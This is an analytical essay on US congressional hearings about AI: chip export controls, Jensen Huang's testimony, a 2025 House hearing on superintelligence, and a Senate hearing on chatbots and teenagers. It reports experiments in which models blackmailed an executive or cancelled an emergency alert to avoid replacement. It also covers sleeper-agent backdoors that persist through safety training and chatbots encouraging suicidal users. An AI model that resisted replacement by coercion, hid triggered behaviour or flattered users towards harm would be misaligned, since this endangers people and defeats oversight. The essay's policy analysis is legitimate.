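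Most members at the 2025 hearings spoke as if the question were settled, but Moolenaar asked Clark how the United States could restrict chips and still spread American technology abroad. Clark answered that it should keep chips out of China and make sure that cloud companies elsewhere were not "accidentally selling compute to our rivals". Moolenaar next asked Mahnken about the Cold War instead of following up on rented chips.

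### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told the June hearing that smugglers had taken an estimated 100,000 advanced chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in 2024. That was half as many as the Memphis computer contained, though chips scattered among many buyers cannot train one large model together. Moolenaar had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify where their advanced chips were and report any diversions they found.

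Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods the bill would allow: inspections, company statements and signals from the chips themselves. To use chip signals, a trusted server could send a coded question that only one particular chip can answer. If the reply arrives *t* seconds later, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A reply from Shanghai would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

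The industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not confirm this, and nothing was in writing. Still, Foster had put the technical question to the engineers instead of relying on the association's letter, and he learned more than most members could in five minutes of questioning at a hearing.

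Tracking chips would not stop a Chinese company from renting time on chips in Malaysia, because the chips stay where their owner says they are. The company can send its data over the internet and download the finished model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that Chinese companies were doing this legally, and that a US agency had begun to study the practice after the release of a Chinese model called Kimi K3. Blumenthal had raised this loophole in September 2023, along with Smith's remedy of making cloud companies check who their customers are.

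The House passed a bill to close the loophole that let Chinese AI firms use advanced chips remotely, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against such use. Moolenaar welcomed the rule in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying China had exploited such loopholes "for years". He now treated rented computing power as part of the problem, though he also said the chips were "not for sale" to China, even though sales had not been the issue.

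### Jensen Huang before the Senate Banking Committee

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Republican senators in private in December 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that John Kennedy skipped the meeting because he did not consider Huang an objective source on sales to China, and that Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, wanted Huang to testify in public. Huang declined an invitation in June 2026. He appeared on 3 December, after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware.

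Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, described the export problem well in his opening statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He listed smuggling, middlemen in other countries and "remote access workarounds", and named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese developers were using American chips. He then said that if chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Blocking shipments to China would deal with smuggling, but it would not stop a Chinese company from renting a chip that stays in Malaysia.

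Scott asked whether Megaspeed or anyone else was smuggling chips. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang admitted he believed someone was smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He explained that Nvidia sold chips to computer makers, which sold finished machines to data centres and cloud companies, and that the leaks happened along the way. Huang maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law, and a Justice Department official said that day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

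Warren accused Huang of lying about smuggling and Megaspeed. Her opening statement moved quickly between Nvidia's own sales to China and the chips that smugglers had taken there. The government can stop Nvidia's sales by changing the rules, but smuggling is already illegal, and stopping it takes investigators. Warren seemed to understand this, since she called both for new laws and for the Commerce Department to use its existing powers. At the end of the hearing she asked Huang whether the Justice Department, the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security had questioned him about smuggling. ABC News' *Jensen Huang testimony live updates* (2026) quotes him as answering, "Not that I recall." The president had said that officials had found nothing unlawful, and Warren had raised real doubt about how hard they had looked.

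Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked about both the affair and the chips. In *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), a commentator's edited transcript, about half of his questions concern the affair. He had a plausible reason to ask about it, since Alice Huang had reportedly told customers that her connections at Nvidia could get them chips. Jensen Huang denied this. Van Hollen then asked why Nvidia had supplied Megaspeed when American companies were "clamoring" for the same chips. No senator had made that argument at the Commerce hearing in May 2025, and it is one of the best reasons to care about exports even when no chip reaches China.

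Van Hollen also asked whether Nvidia had checked Megaspeed's affiliates. Huang said Nvidia's site visits had found no evidence of diversion, but admitted that the company was learning about the affiliates "through media reports". The question was a good one because an inspector who counts the chips in one company's data centre will miss any that belong to a related company. Van Hollen had been less accurate about the October 2023 rules, which he described as covering companies that the Chinese government owned or controlled. The rules also covered foreign branches of private companies headquartered in China.

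Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, also pressed Huang on affiliates, then asked why he supported selling any chips to China. He said older American chips should be able to compete there if the government permitted it. Britt called this "totally unacceptable". She had reason to worry, since a buyer can often make up for slower chips by using more of them, and DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had deliberately limited. The argument for Huang's position is that Chinese developers who cannot buy American chips will help improve Chinese ones. In Mollman and Feldman's account, Britt attributed Huang's mistakes to arrogance, which does not answer that argument.

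Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, concentrated on whether Huang had misled Nvidia's board about his relationships. He called for subpoenas of the directors and told Huang, "I don't believe a single word that you say." Ricketts also appears to be interested in chips, since Decoding Fox News quotes Scott naming him as one of three senators on the committee with their own export control legislation.

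CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reported that "major portions" of the hearing also focused on the affair, but did not quantify this. Some of the questions about the affair, including those about its dates, were relevant to whether a personal relationship had influenced Nvidia's sales or weakened its checks on a customer. But the time spent on the dates left less time to ask how those checks worked.

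On location tracking, Huang (2026) told senators in his written statement, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that Nvidia had developed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. At the hearing, he added that some customers and countries might not accept it. Smugglers can refuse a voluntary system, so it is least likely to cover the buyers who most need watching. That is the main argument for a legal requirement like the one in Moolenaar's bill.

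Andy Kim, the New Jersey Democrat who had tested the case for exports in May 2025, asked the clearest question about remote access. He asked how Nvidia kept track of companies that rented out its chips, including to customers with possible links to China's military. Huang replied that the renters were "not my customers" and that identifying the final users was "a real problem for the world, for us." Kim had identified the limit of what a chipmaker can check. The cloud companies that rent out the chips are better placed to know who uses them, but none of them testified at the hearing.

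## June 2025: superintelligence at a House hearing on China

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on 25 June 2025, seven weeks after Altman's second Senate appearance. The announced topic was how America could "outpace authoritarian regimes" in AI (House Select Committee on China, 2025), and much of the hearing dealt with DeepSeek, chips and electricity. But two of the three witnesses, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, also warned that AI might do things its makers never intended, whichever country built it. Members had to consider that danger alongside the race against China.

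### Beall's two races

Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races. The first was a competition with China for economic, military and political advantage, with AI as a new tool. The second was the race to superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". He said leading scientists feared that people could lose control of very advanced systems. He thought the world could face a crisis if any nation developed superintelligence now, particularly a hostile one.

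In a race for markets or weapons, a country gains by moving faster than its rival. But if nobody knows how to control superintelligence, the country that builds it first may lose along with everyone else, and moving faster leaves less time for the research that might prevent this.

Beall had been blunter a few weeks earlier in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025), a talk to AI researchers and officials. He said that "conflating these races invites catastrophe" and that the race to AGI could only be survived. He called for a treaty with China and said the government might even have to nationalise AI development. At the hearing, he asked for a classified programme to test AI systems for loss of control, and for a "narrow dialogue with China" if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

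The two races Beall described are hard to separate in practice. He wanted the US to win the commercial race through deregulation, faster military adoption and worldwide deployment of American AI. But the chips, researchers and revenue that serve that race also help companies build superintelligence. A government that wanted to speed up one race and slow the other would need to know where ordinary progress becomes dangerous. Beall did not suggest where to draw that line until a member asked him.

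### Clark's forecast

In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) predicted that "powerful AI" could be built by late 2026 or early 2027. He defined it as a major advance on existing systems and compared it to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Clark was less consistent when he answered questions. He told Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, that Anthropic expected "truly transformative technology" at the end of 2026. He told Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, that very powerful systems would arrive in "single-digit years", a phrase that covers anything up to nine years. In written answers in September, he returned to 2026 and 2027. That December, Tarun Chhabra, also of Anthropic, told senators that powerful AI would arrive "during this Administration", which ends in January 2029 (Chhabra, 2025).

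No member asked Clark which version he meant, but Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, used the forecast to get a deadline for safety tests, which Hawley had failed to do with Amodei's forecast in July 2023. Khanna asked whether companies should have to let a third party verify the safety of some high-risk AI. Clark said it was too early to decide and that the country needed agreed tests first. When Khanna asked by when, Clark said ideally within a year, before powerful AI arrived. Khanna then moved on to jobs without asking how Congress could pass a testing law in time if it waited for the tests.

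As of early December 2026, the period Clark forecast has just begun. His forecast has clearly come true under his looser definition, since leading models now often finish software tasks that take people a day or more. The "country of geniuses" is a much higher standard. Companies can run large teams of agents that contribute to research, but people still direct much of the work. Clark was closer to the truth than a member who assumed such systems were decades away, and his forecast was a sound reason to act in 2025.

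### Krishnamoorthi's film clip and the AGI Safety Act

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, showed a clip that he said came from *The Matrix* and described it as humanity fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control." He defined AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. The definition was reasonable, and its second half explained why AGI might be harder to control than a chatbot.

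Krishnamoorthi had used a film about AI escaping human control to introduce a different danger. In his next sentence, he said that China was trying to dominate the field, and that the result would be AGI used to "surveil and suppress us". Such a system would be dangerous because it did what the Chinese Communist Party wanted, not because it had escaped control.

 

Krishnamoorthi said nobody should release AI, "whether it is American AI or Chinese AI", until "we know it is safe". He was working on the AGI Safety Act, a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people, requirements he called "just common sense".

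Krishnamoorthi identified what safe AGI would have to be like but did not ask the witnesses whether anyone could build it. Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, agreed with this sensible goal but pointed out that no one has any idea how to ensure that AGI shares human values. A regulator would also need a test that a system could not pass just by behaving well while people watched. Fines and prison deter people but may not deter an AI system, so the law would have to punish the company. A rule that applied only at release would come too late if a system escaped during testing.

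### Blackmail and hidden behaviour

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about two Anthropic experiments. In one, a blackmail test, researchers had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company with access to its emails. The emails implied that a new system would soon replace Claude and that the person responsible for the replacement was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the company kept it running.

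Days before the hearing, Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. The results show that models from several companies would take a harmful option nobody had asked them to take. They do not predict how often an office assistant would blackmail someone, because the researchers had deliberately left the models few options other than failure or harm.

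Dunn described the test fairly well, though he ran together the names of ChatGPT and Claude. He noticed that Claude had made no apparent effort to check whether the affair was real. Then he asked whether he should worry that his own computer might turn on him and use his banking data. Clark told him not to worry, because companies do this research and publish it, but publishing a fault does not fix it. A better answer would have been that the test was contrived, and that the risk would grow as people gave AI agents more access to their private information.

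*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial improvement on the original blackmail tests. The wider problem remained, however. In new simulations, models from several companies secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts.

Dunn next asked whether Chinese AI could go into "a sleeper mode" and behave one way for six months and another way afterwards. Anthropic had tested something close to this in an experiment published in 2024, in which it trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when they gave it as 2024. A model has no clock, but its instructions often include the date, so a change after six months is quite possible.

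The researchers then tried to remove the hidden behaviour with standard safety training, but it often survived, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research. They also tried adversarial training, which means finding prompts that make a model misbehave and training it not to respond that way. In some cases this taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so it looked safer but kept the hidden behaviour.

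Testing every possible trigger is not feasible. If the trigger is four words in a particular order, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possibilities. A tester who tried a million every second for a month would cover less than 0.03 percent of them. In practice testers use cleverer methods, but Clark said that even Anthropic would need about a month to check one model for this kind of behaviour.

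"I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. He was right not to be reassured by Clark's answers. But Dunn's question covered only part of the problem, because anyone who can tamper with a model's training can plant a trigger, in America as well as China. Tim Fist had warned another House subcommittee about such back doors in April.

Krishnamoorthi had already asked about a more extreme scenario in Anthropic's study. An AI called Alex could cancel an emergency alert and leave Kyle, the executive who planned to replace it, to die in an overheated server room. Krishnamoorthi asked Clark to confirm that Alex had chosen to save itself and, in effect, kill Kyle. Clark talked about "edge-case scenarios", but when Krishnamoorthi pressed him, he said that this was correct. In a chart reproduced by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, GPT-4.5 cancelled the alert in 7 percent of runs,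 Claude Opus 4 in 65 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in 94 percent. Krishnamoorthi did not mention that Kyle was fictional or that Anthropic itself called the set-up "extremely contrived".

### Moran on AI that builds AI

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, gave the best technical explanation of any member that day. He said programmers used to write each rule that software followed, but a modern AI system "effectively writes the rules" itself, which is a fair summary of training. He added that AI would soon be able to do its own research and development, sometimes in ways people could not control.

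Clark's written testimony included evidence for this from Anthropic's tests of how much different models could speed up the training of another AI model. Claude Sonnet 3.6, released in October 2024, achieved a median speed-up of about 26 percent. Claude Opus 4, released seven months later, reached 200 percent, compared with 400 percent for an experienced human engineer. Moran's "soon" was accurate, since by late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading companies.

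He then asked how America could make the most of automated AI research while keeping China from doing the same. Clark answered that "you wouldn't want an AI system that very occasionally tries to blackmail you" to design its successor. The successor might inherit the fault or hide it better, and engineers would understand less about how it worked. Clark's example applied to American companies at least as much as to Chinese ones.

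Moran also asked what red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall put it at the point where an AGI-level system could build its own successors, which he said was where the danger started. This gave his two-races argument the dividing line it had needed. Moran "absolutely" agreed that it was a critical red line, then said America had to win the race. He did not remark that Beall's line wasn't limited to China, or that American companies might cross it first.

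Moran kept working on the issue, and in July 2026 he and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown. The bill starts with American companies, unlike Moran's question at the hearing. Like the recalls Blumenthal discussed in July 2023, a shutdown would not reach copies of a system on other people's computers.

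### Tokuda and Moulton run out of time

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, most directly challenged the idea of a race. She spent most of her turn on budget cuts and on whether AI companies should help pay for infrastructure. With little time left, she told Beall that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, with consequences for everyone, and whether any country, "including our own", could accidentally create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with.

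Tokuda understood that the danger from uncontrolled AI does not depend on which country wins. She also observed that today's unreliable models were probably the simplest systems people would ever have to manage. Staff may have written her question, but it followed closely from what Beall had just said. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, from If Anyone Builds It, later quoted her but left out her reference to Beall's testimony, which makes her sound as if she had reached the conclusion independently.

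Tokuda asked the witnesses to reply for the record. Clark's written answers include replies to Moulton and to Haley Stevens, who is not on the attendance list, but none to Tokuda.

Moulton had asked for an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit what adversaries might do with AI "at the extremes". He thought American companies were already following good norms on their own and that "the concern is China". Focusing on China makes sense for autonomous weapons, since a country that cares less about civilian deaths may use them more freely. It does not make sense for loss of control, because Clark had just testified that models from every major AI company behaved badly in the blackmail test.

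Mahnken, the defence scholar, told Moulton that the world was very far from such an agreement. Beall suggested that the United States should decide what it wanted on nuclear stability, autonomous weapons and superintelligence, but Moulton's time ran out just as Beall reached superintelligence. Moulton asked Clark to answer in writing. The written question was about "the military use of AI", and Clark's answer covered keeping people involved in high-risk decisions, export controls and government testing, but not superintelligence.

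### Torres and Johnson on winning

Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, used the word superintelligence as confidently as Beall but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He said the first country to reach it would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. He wanted America to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project.

Torres assumed that a country that builds superintelligence will be able to use it, though Beall had told him less than an hour earlier that this might be false. Torres asked Clark a good question, whether the Manhattan Project was a false analogy. Clark answered that private companies, not the government, had created frontier AI, but that America should keep the necessary energy and computing power at home. Neither of them mentioned that a bomb has no goals of its own, and Torres went on to energy policy. The Manhattan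 Project also offers a warning about races, because it continued after Allied investigators had found, by late 1944, that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He then told Beall, "You noted that if we lose this race, it could trigger a global crisis," and concluded, "We have got to win." Beall had actually said that the crisis could come if any nation, including the United States, built superintelligence.

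Johnson next asked Clark whether getting safety right would slow America down. Clark said that so far he saw no trade-off, and compared AI to cars, which he said sell better because they have seat belts and airbags. The comparison fits faults that customers notice and will pay to avoid better than it fits a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people, and the government eventually had to require both seat belts and airbags. Later, when Khanna asked about mandatory checks, Clark spoke of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible". No member pointed out that this was the trade-off he had told Johnson he did not see.

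Johnson was not satisfied and turned to Mahnken, who said that too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow the country down. Mahnken (2025) had warned in *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* that America could fail if "we take counsel of our fears". He suspected China was not having a similar conversation about risk.

Johnson was right that some safety work costs time, since a company cannot release a model while it waits for test results. But the size of America's lead is what matters in a race. Clark estimated that DeepSeek's R1 models were about six months behind the American frontier at release. If China's pace stayed the same, three extra months of testing would have cut that lead in half. Beall had similarly told LaHood that America could move forward while slowing China down. Mahnken also described China as a "fast follower", and Mowshowitz saw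 that this weakens the case for haste, because if China copies American advances, a faster America gives it more to copy.

### How serious was the discussion?

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". Mowshowitz thought some of the questions were excellent, but that most of the discussion assumed without argument that what mattered was whether democracies or authoritarian states won. He was also disappointed in Clark, who he thought repeatedly stopped short of telling members how bad the situation was.

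Counting the questions in the transcript from the House Select Committee on the CCP supports both of them. Fourteen members asked roughly 41 questions, counted the same way as for the earlier hearings. Six of the questions, or 15 percent, were about AI that turns against its users, escapes human control or builds its successors. The comparable share was about 3 percent in May 2023 and 8 percent in September 2024. The other 35 included Torres's about the Manhattan Project and many about chips, energy, jobs and China.

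The six questions came from two Democrats, Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda, and two Republicans, Dunn and Moran. This fits the finding in *What Washington Says About AGI* that taking AGI seriously does not follow party lines. Wildeford's claim is weaker if seriousness means questioning witnesses in depth. In July 2023, all three Senate witnesses warned of catastrophe, and Blumenthal pursued the subject through several answers. No House member pursued it that far in June 2025, partly because each had five minutes.

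People who only read the news could easily have missed the discussion of superintelligence. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* quoted Krishnamoorthi on China's push to dominate AGI but left out his demand that American AI also be safe before release. It quoted Johnson's question about speed but did not mention Tokuda's or Moran's questions.

### Fearing superintelligence and racing towards it

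Several members seemed to believe both that superintelligence might be uncontrollable and that America had to build it first. These beliefs are compatible if someone is going to build it anyway. Mike Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, gave this reason when Axios (2025) asked him about loss of control. He acknowledged risks but said he "would rather have the United States government with this capability" than China's.

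A member could also believe that American companies are better at controlling AI. Clark encouraged this belief when he said of the risk in the blackmail test that "we can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." Anthropic's own results gave it only mixed support. DeepSeek-R1 was the worst model on the chart of simulated killings, but it blackmailed people less often than Claude Opus 4. American companies published more about their tests, and Clark said DeepSeek's models refused far fewer dangerous requests, but neither point shows that American companies could control superintelligence.

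The argument for racing also depends on how much the race itself adds to the danger. Suppose, using invented figures, a member values a future with controlled American superintelligence at 100, one with controlled Chinese superintelligence at 20, and one in which people lose control at 0. If *a* is the chance that America builds superintelligence first and *p* is the chance of losing control, the expected value is (1 − *p*) × (100*a* + 20(1 − *a*)).

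If racing gives America an 80 percent chance of being first but leaves so little time for safety that *p* is 50 percent, the result is 42. If an agreement to slow down cuts America's chance to 50 percent but reduces *p* to 10 percent, the result is 54, so the agreement is better even for someone who strongly prefers an American victory. Racing is better if its risk of losing control is below about 36 percent. Racing also looks better if China would probably cheat on the agreement, which is why Beall insisted on verification.

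A member who wants to race therefore needs to ask how likely loss of control is, how much that risk would fall with extra time, and whether anyone could verify a deal. Tokuda and Moulton each approached part of this problem, but nobody put it to the witnesses as a choice. Some members later rejected the race altogether. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar proposed in September 2026, would forbid anyone from developing superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Its definition of superintelligence includes AI that only matches people across a broad range of tasks, which most witnesses would have called AGI, so the ban would cover systems much less capable than the kind Beall had described. But an American law would not bind China, and a member who shared Kuiken's view would want to know what would happen there after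 America stopped.

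## September 2025: senators hear from parents about chatbots and teenagers

On 16 September 2025, three parents told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on crime what had happened to their children after months of talking to chatbots. Josh Hawley chaired the hearing, and six other senators came. No company testified. Hawley had asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to testify or send someone, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

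Megan Garcia's son Sewell died by suicide in 2024 at age 14. He had spent months talking to companions on Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters. Matthew Raine's son Adam died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16. He had started using ChatGPT for homework, and Raine said it became his closest companion and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. A Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe said her son began harming himself after using Character.AI and was in residential treatment.

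All three families were suing, so senators heard one side of cases that no court had decided. The saved chats are strong evidence of what the chatbots wrote, but it is much harder to establish how far those messages caused what followed.

### How a chatbot comes to encourage a distressed user

After a model has learned to predict text, people compare pairs of its answers, and the company trains it to give the kind they prefer. People often prefer to hear that they are right. Suppose, with invented figures, that raters choose an agreeing answer over a challenging one 55 percent of the time. The usual statistical model converts this into a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Full training multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by e^(0.2/β), where β is a setting that limits how far the model can move from its original behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds become about 7.4 times as high,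 and a model that agreed half the time will agree 88 percent of the time.

A company can therefore build a chatbot that flatters users without meaning to. OpenAI did so with an update to GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. It withdrew the update in April 2025 and admitted that it had relied too much on users' immediate reactions. A company can also build such a chatbot on purpose, by rewarding responses that keep people talking. An outsider reading the chats cannot easily tell whether the company intended the flattery.

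Safeguards can also weaken during long conversations, as OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025. The model processes the earlier conversation before each reply, and hundreds of despairing messages can outweigh training that consisted mostly of short exchanges. Even a safeguard that never weakened would be risky in a conversation that long. If a model handles 99 of every 100 dangerous messages safely, and its failures are independent, it has an 87 percent chance of failing at least once in 200 such messages.

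The problem carries over from one conversation to the next because the company's software saves notes or passages from old chats as "memory" and adds them to new ones. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that tests technology used by children, testified that Meta's chatbot brought up suicide plans and disordered eating unprompted in later conversations with test accounts.

Companion personas add another difficulty. If a developer or user instructs a model to play a girlfriend or a therapist, playing the part well may lead it to claim that it is human or holds a licence. The model would have to drop the role to tell the user to find a real person.

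If a chatbot has a stricter version for minors, age checks determine who gets it. Users can easily give a false date of birth, and asking for identity documents means collecting sensitive data from everyone. Some companies estimate age from behaviour instead. If 100 of 1,000 users are minors and the software correctly classifies 90 percent of each group, it will flag 90 minors, miss the other ten, and wrongly flag 90 adults.

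### Deliberate design or a defective product

Richard Blumenthal gave the most accurate short description of the fault, calling the chatbot "a product that is overly sympathetic to the user". He compared it to a car with bad brakes, which a manufacturer can sell without wanting anyone to crash. He also asked Torney and Mitch Prinstein, of the American Psychological Association, whether chatbots encouraged self-harm "on purpose". Torney blamed weak guardrails and the chatbots' tendency to agree with users. Prinstein pointed out that models are trained on the whole internet, including forums that encourage self-harm.

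Blumenthal then concluded that safeguards were "not really that difficult" to build, and Prinstein agreed. That was too optimistic. Companies can do more, but engineers know much less about how to specify good judgement in a conversation about despair than about how to specify and test a brake.

Amy Klobuchar understood two of the mechanisms. She said that chatbots often tell users what they want to hear, and saw that this could worsen political polarisation as well as a teenager's distress. She also noticed in Raine's written testimony that ChatGPT referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times, but went on encouraging him when he ignored the referrals. She called such measures "well-intended" but inadequate, though she did not ask why the safeguard had failed.

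Her point also affects how to read Raine's most striking figure, that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. Some of those mentions were presumably warnings or referrals, so the quoted messages are better evidence of encouragement than the total is.

Hawley attributed nearly everything to profit. He said companies "know exactly what is going on" and told Torney that none of this was happening by accident. He had good evidence for this in the case of sexual conversations with minors, because leaked guidelines that somebody at Meta had approved described "romantic or sensual" chats with children as acceptable. But he also said that Character.AI, a different company, had "the same policy", and a Meta document is not evidence of that. He produced no evidence that any company wanted its chatbot to encourage suicide.

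He described the chatbot itself in similar terms, saying it had "sought to undermine" Doe as a parent. A model playing a sympathetic friend to a boy angry about screen limits may well take his side against his parents and his church without any plan to separate them, though the effect on the family could be just as bad.

Marsha Blackburn and Katie Britt mostly treated chatbots as a new form of social media. Blackburn asked Torney about "the unwillingness of social media" to deal with the problem, and Britt talked about Snapchat and phones in classrooms. Chatbot and social media companies have overlapping business incentives, but a chatbot writes its own messages. Britt also asked Prinstein what happens when chatbots replace friendships, a danger more specific to companion chatbots. Peter Welch arrived late and asked no questions.

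The witnesses had encouraged the emphasis on intent. Garcia said Character.AI had deliberately designed its products to hook children, and Torney said "this wasn't an accident". Nobody on the panel had trained a large model, so senators had no one to explain how rewarding a model for pleasing answers might produce the same behaviour without anyone intending it.

Cory Booker, who missed the hearing, asked in writing whether parental controls were enough or developers should also change what he called the "bias-affirming algorithm". In *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media* (2025), Torney answered that parental controls alone could not fix a problem rooted in design. Chris Coons, also absent, asked what stood in the way of independent testing. Torney replied that his organisation's tests technically broke the terms of service of almost every major platform. The two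 written exchanges went further into causes and evidence than most of the questions at the hearing.

### Why senators found this subject easier

Members spoke with more confidence at this hearing than they had about AGI. The harm had already happened, so they did not have to judge a forecast. Three parents testified, and Dick Durbin said that such testimony brought home "what was an issue far away". Several senators replied as parents or grandparents themselves.

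The senators were also familiar with the law. Hawley and Blumenthal had been state attorneys general, and Durbin was a trial lawyer who had fought the tobacco companies, so they knew what it meant to sue the maker of a dangerous product. When Doe said that Character.AI had pushed her into arbitration and claimed its liability was capped at $100, they could see the problem without understanding neural networks.

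This fluency is good evidence that members understood the families' legal position, but weak evidence that they understood the technology. No one on the panel would dispute the parents' account or argue that some teenagers benefit from chatbots, so senators had little occasion to test their own explanations.

### How common the harm is, and what the companies said

Torney said that three in four teenagers had used AI companions and that only 37 percent of parents knew their children were using AI. Tech Policy Press' *Critical questions for Congress in examining the harm of AI chatbots* (2025) gives the first figure more exactly, as 72 percent, and reports that about one in three teenagers used companions for social interaction or relationships. These figures measure use, and most users may come to no harm.

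In Torney's safety tests, Meta's chatbot gave appropriate help in only about one in five conversations where researchers posing as teenagers made obvious references to suicide. That failure rate is alarming, but the tests didn't measure how often real teenagers have such conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Many would have been suicidal anyway, and some may have received useful help. No senator asked how many children chatbots had harmed, and nobody could have given a reliable answer.

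Blackburn read out a Meta spokesman's reply that reported sexual chats with minors were "so manufactured" as to be hypothetical. She was right to object, given the parents' testimony about another company's product, though the spokesman could have been right that such chats were rare on Meta's.

Sam Altman had published a statement that morning saying OpenAI would estimate users' ages, treat users of uncertain age as minors, and try to contact parents when a young user was thinking about suicide. Hawley held up the statement and dismissed it as a promise to do better, without discussing whether any of the measures would work. Garcia said Character.AI had called her son's last messages confidential trade secrets and had invoked the First Amendment in court. In October the company announced it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters.

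Two days after the hearing, Hawley demanded documents from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, according to his office's press release, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

### What became of the senators' proposals

In his opening statement, Durbin announced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies in federal court for harm their systems caused. Hawley wanted the same right and said reform should start there. Blumenthal wanted a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, like the one in his and Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act. Torney and Garcia asked for age checks and for keeping companion chatbots away from minors.

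Hawley and Blumenthal put those two requests into the GUARD Act in October. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 30 April 2026 while some of the parents watched, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported the vote as 22–0.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Progress by mid-September 2026 |
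|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Durbin, Hawley | Create a federal right to sue AI companies | Introduced September 2025 |
| GUARD Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Ban companions for minors, require age checks and punish companies for some harmful chats | Through Senate committee, April 2026 |
| KIDS Act | Brett Guthrie | Require parental controls, including for chatbots | Passed the House 267–117, June 2026 |
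| Kids Online Safety Act | Blackburn, Blumenthal | Give online platforms a duty of care towards minors | Through Senate committee, August 2026 |
| SAFE KIDS Act | John Curtis, Adam Schiff | Set federal rules on chatbot safety, privacy and parental control | Introduced June 2026 |

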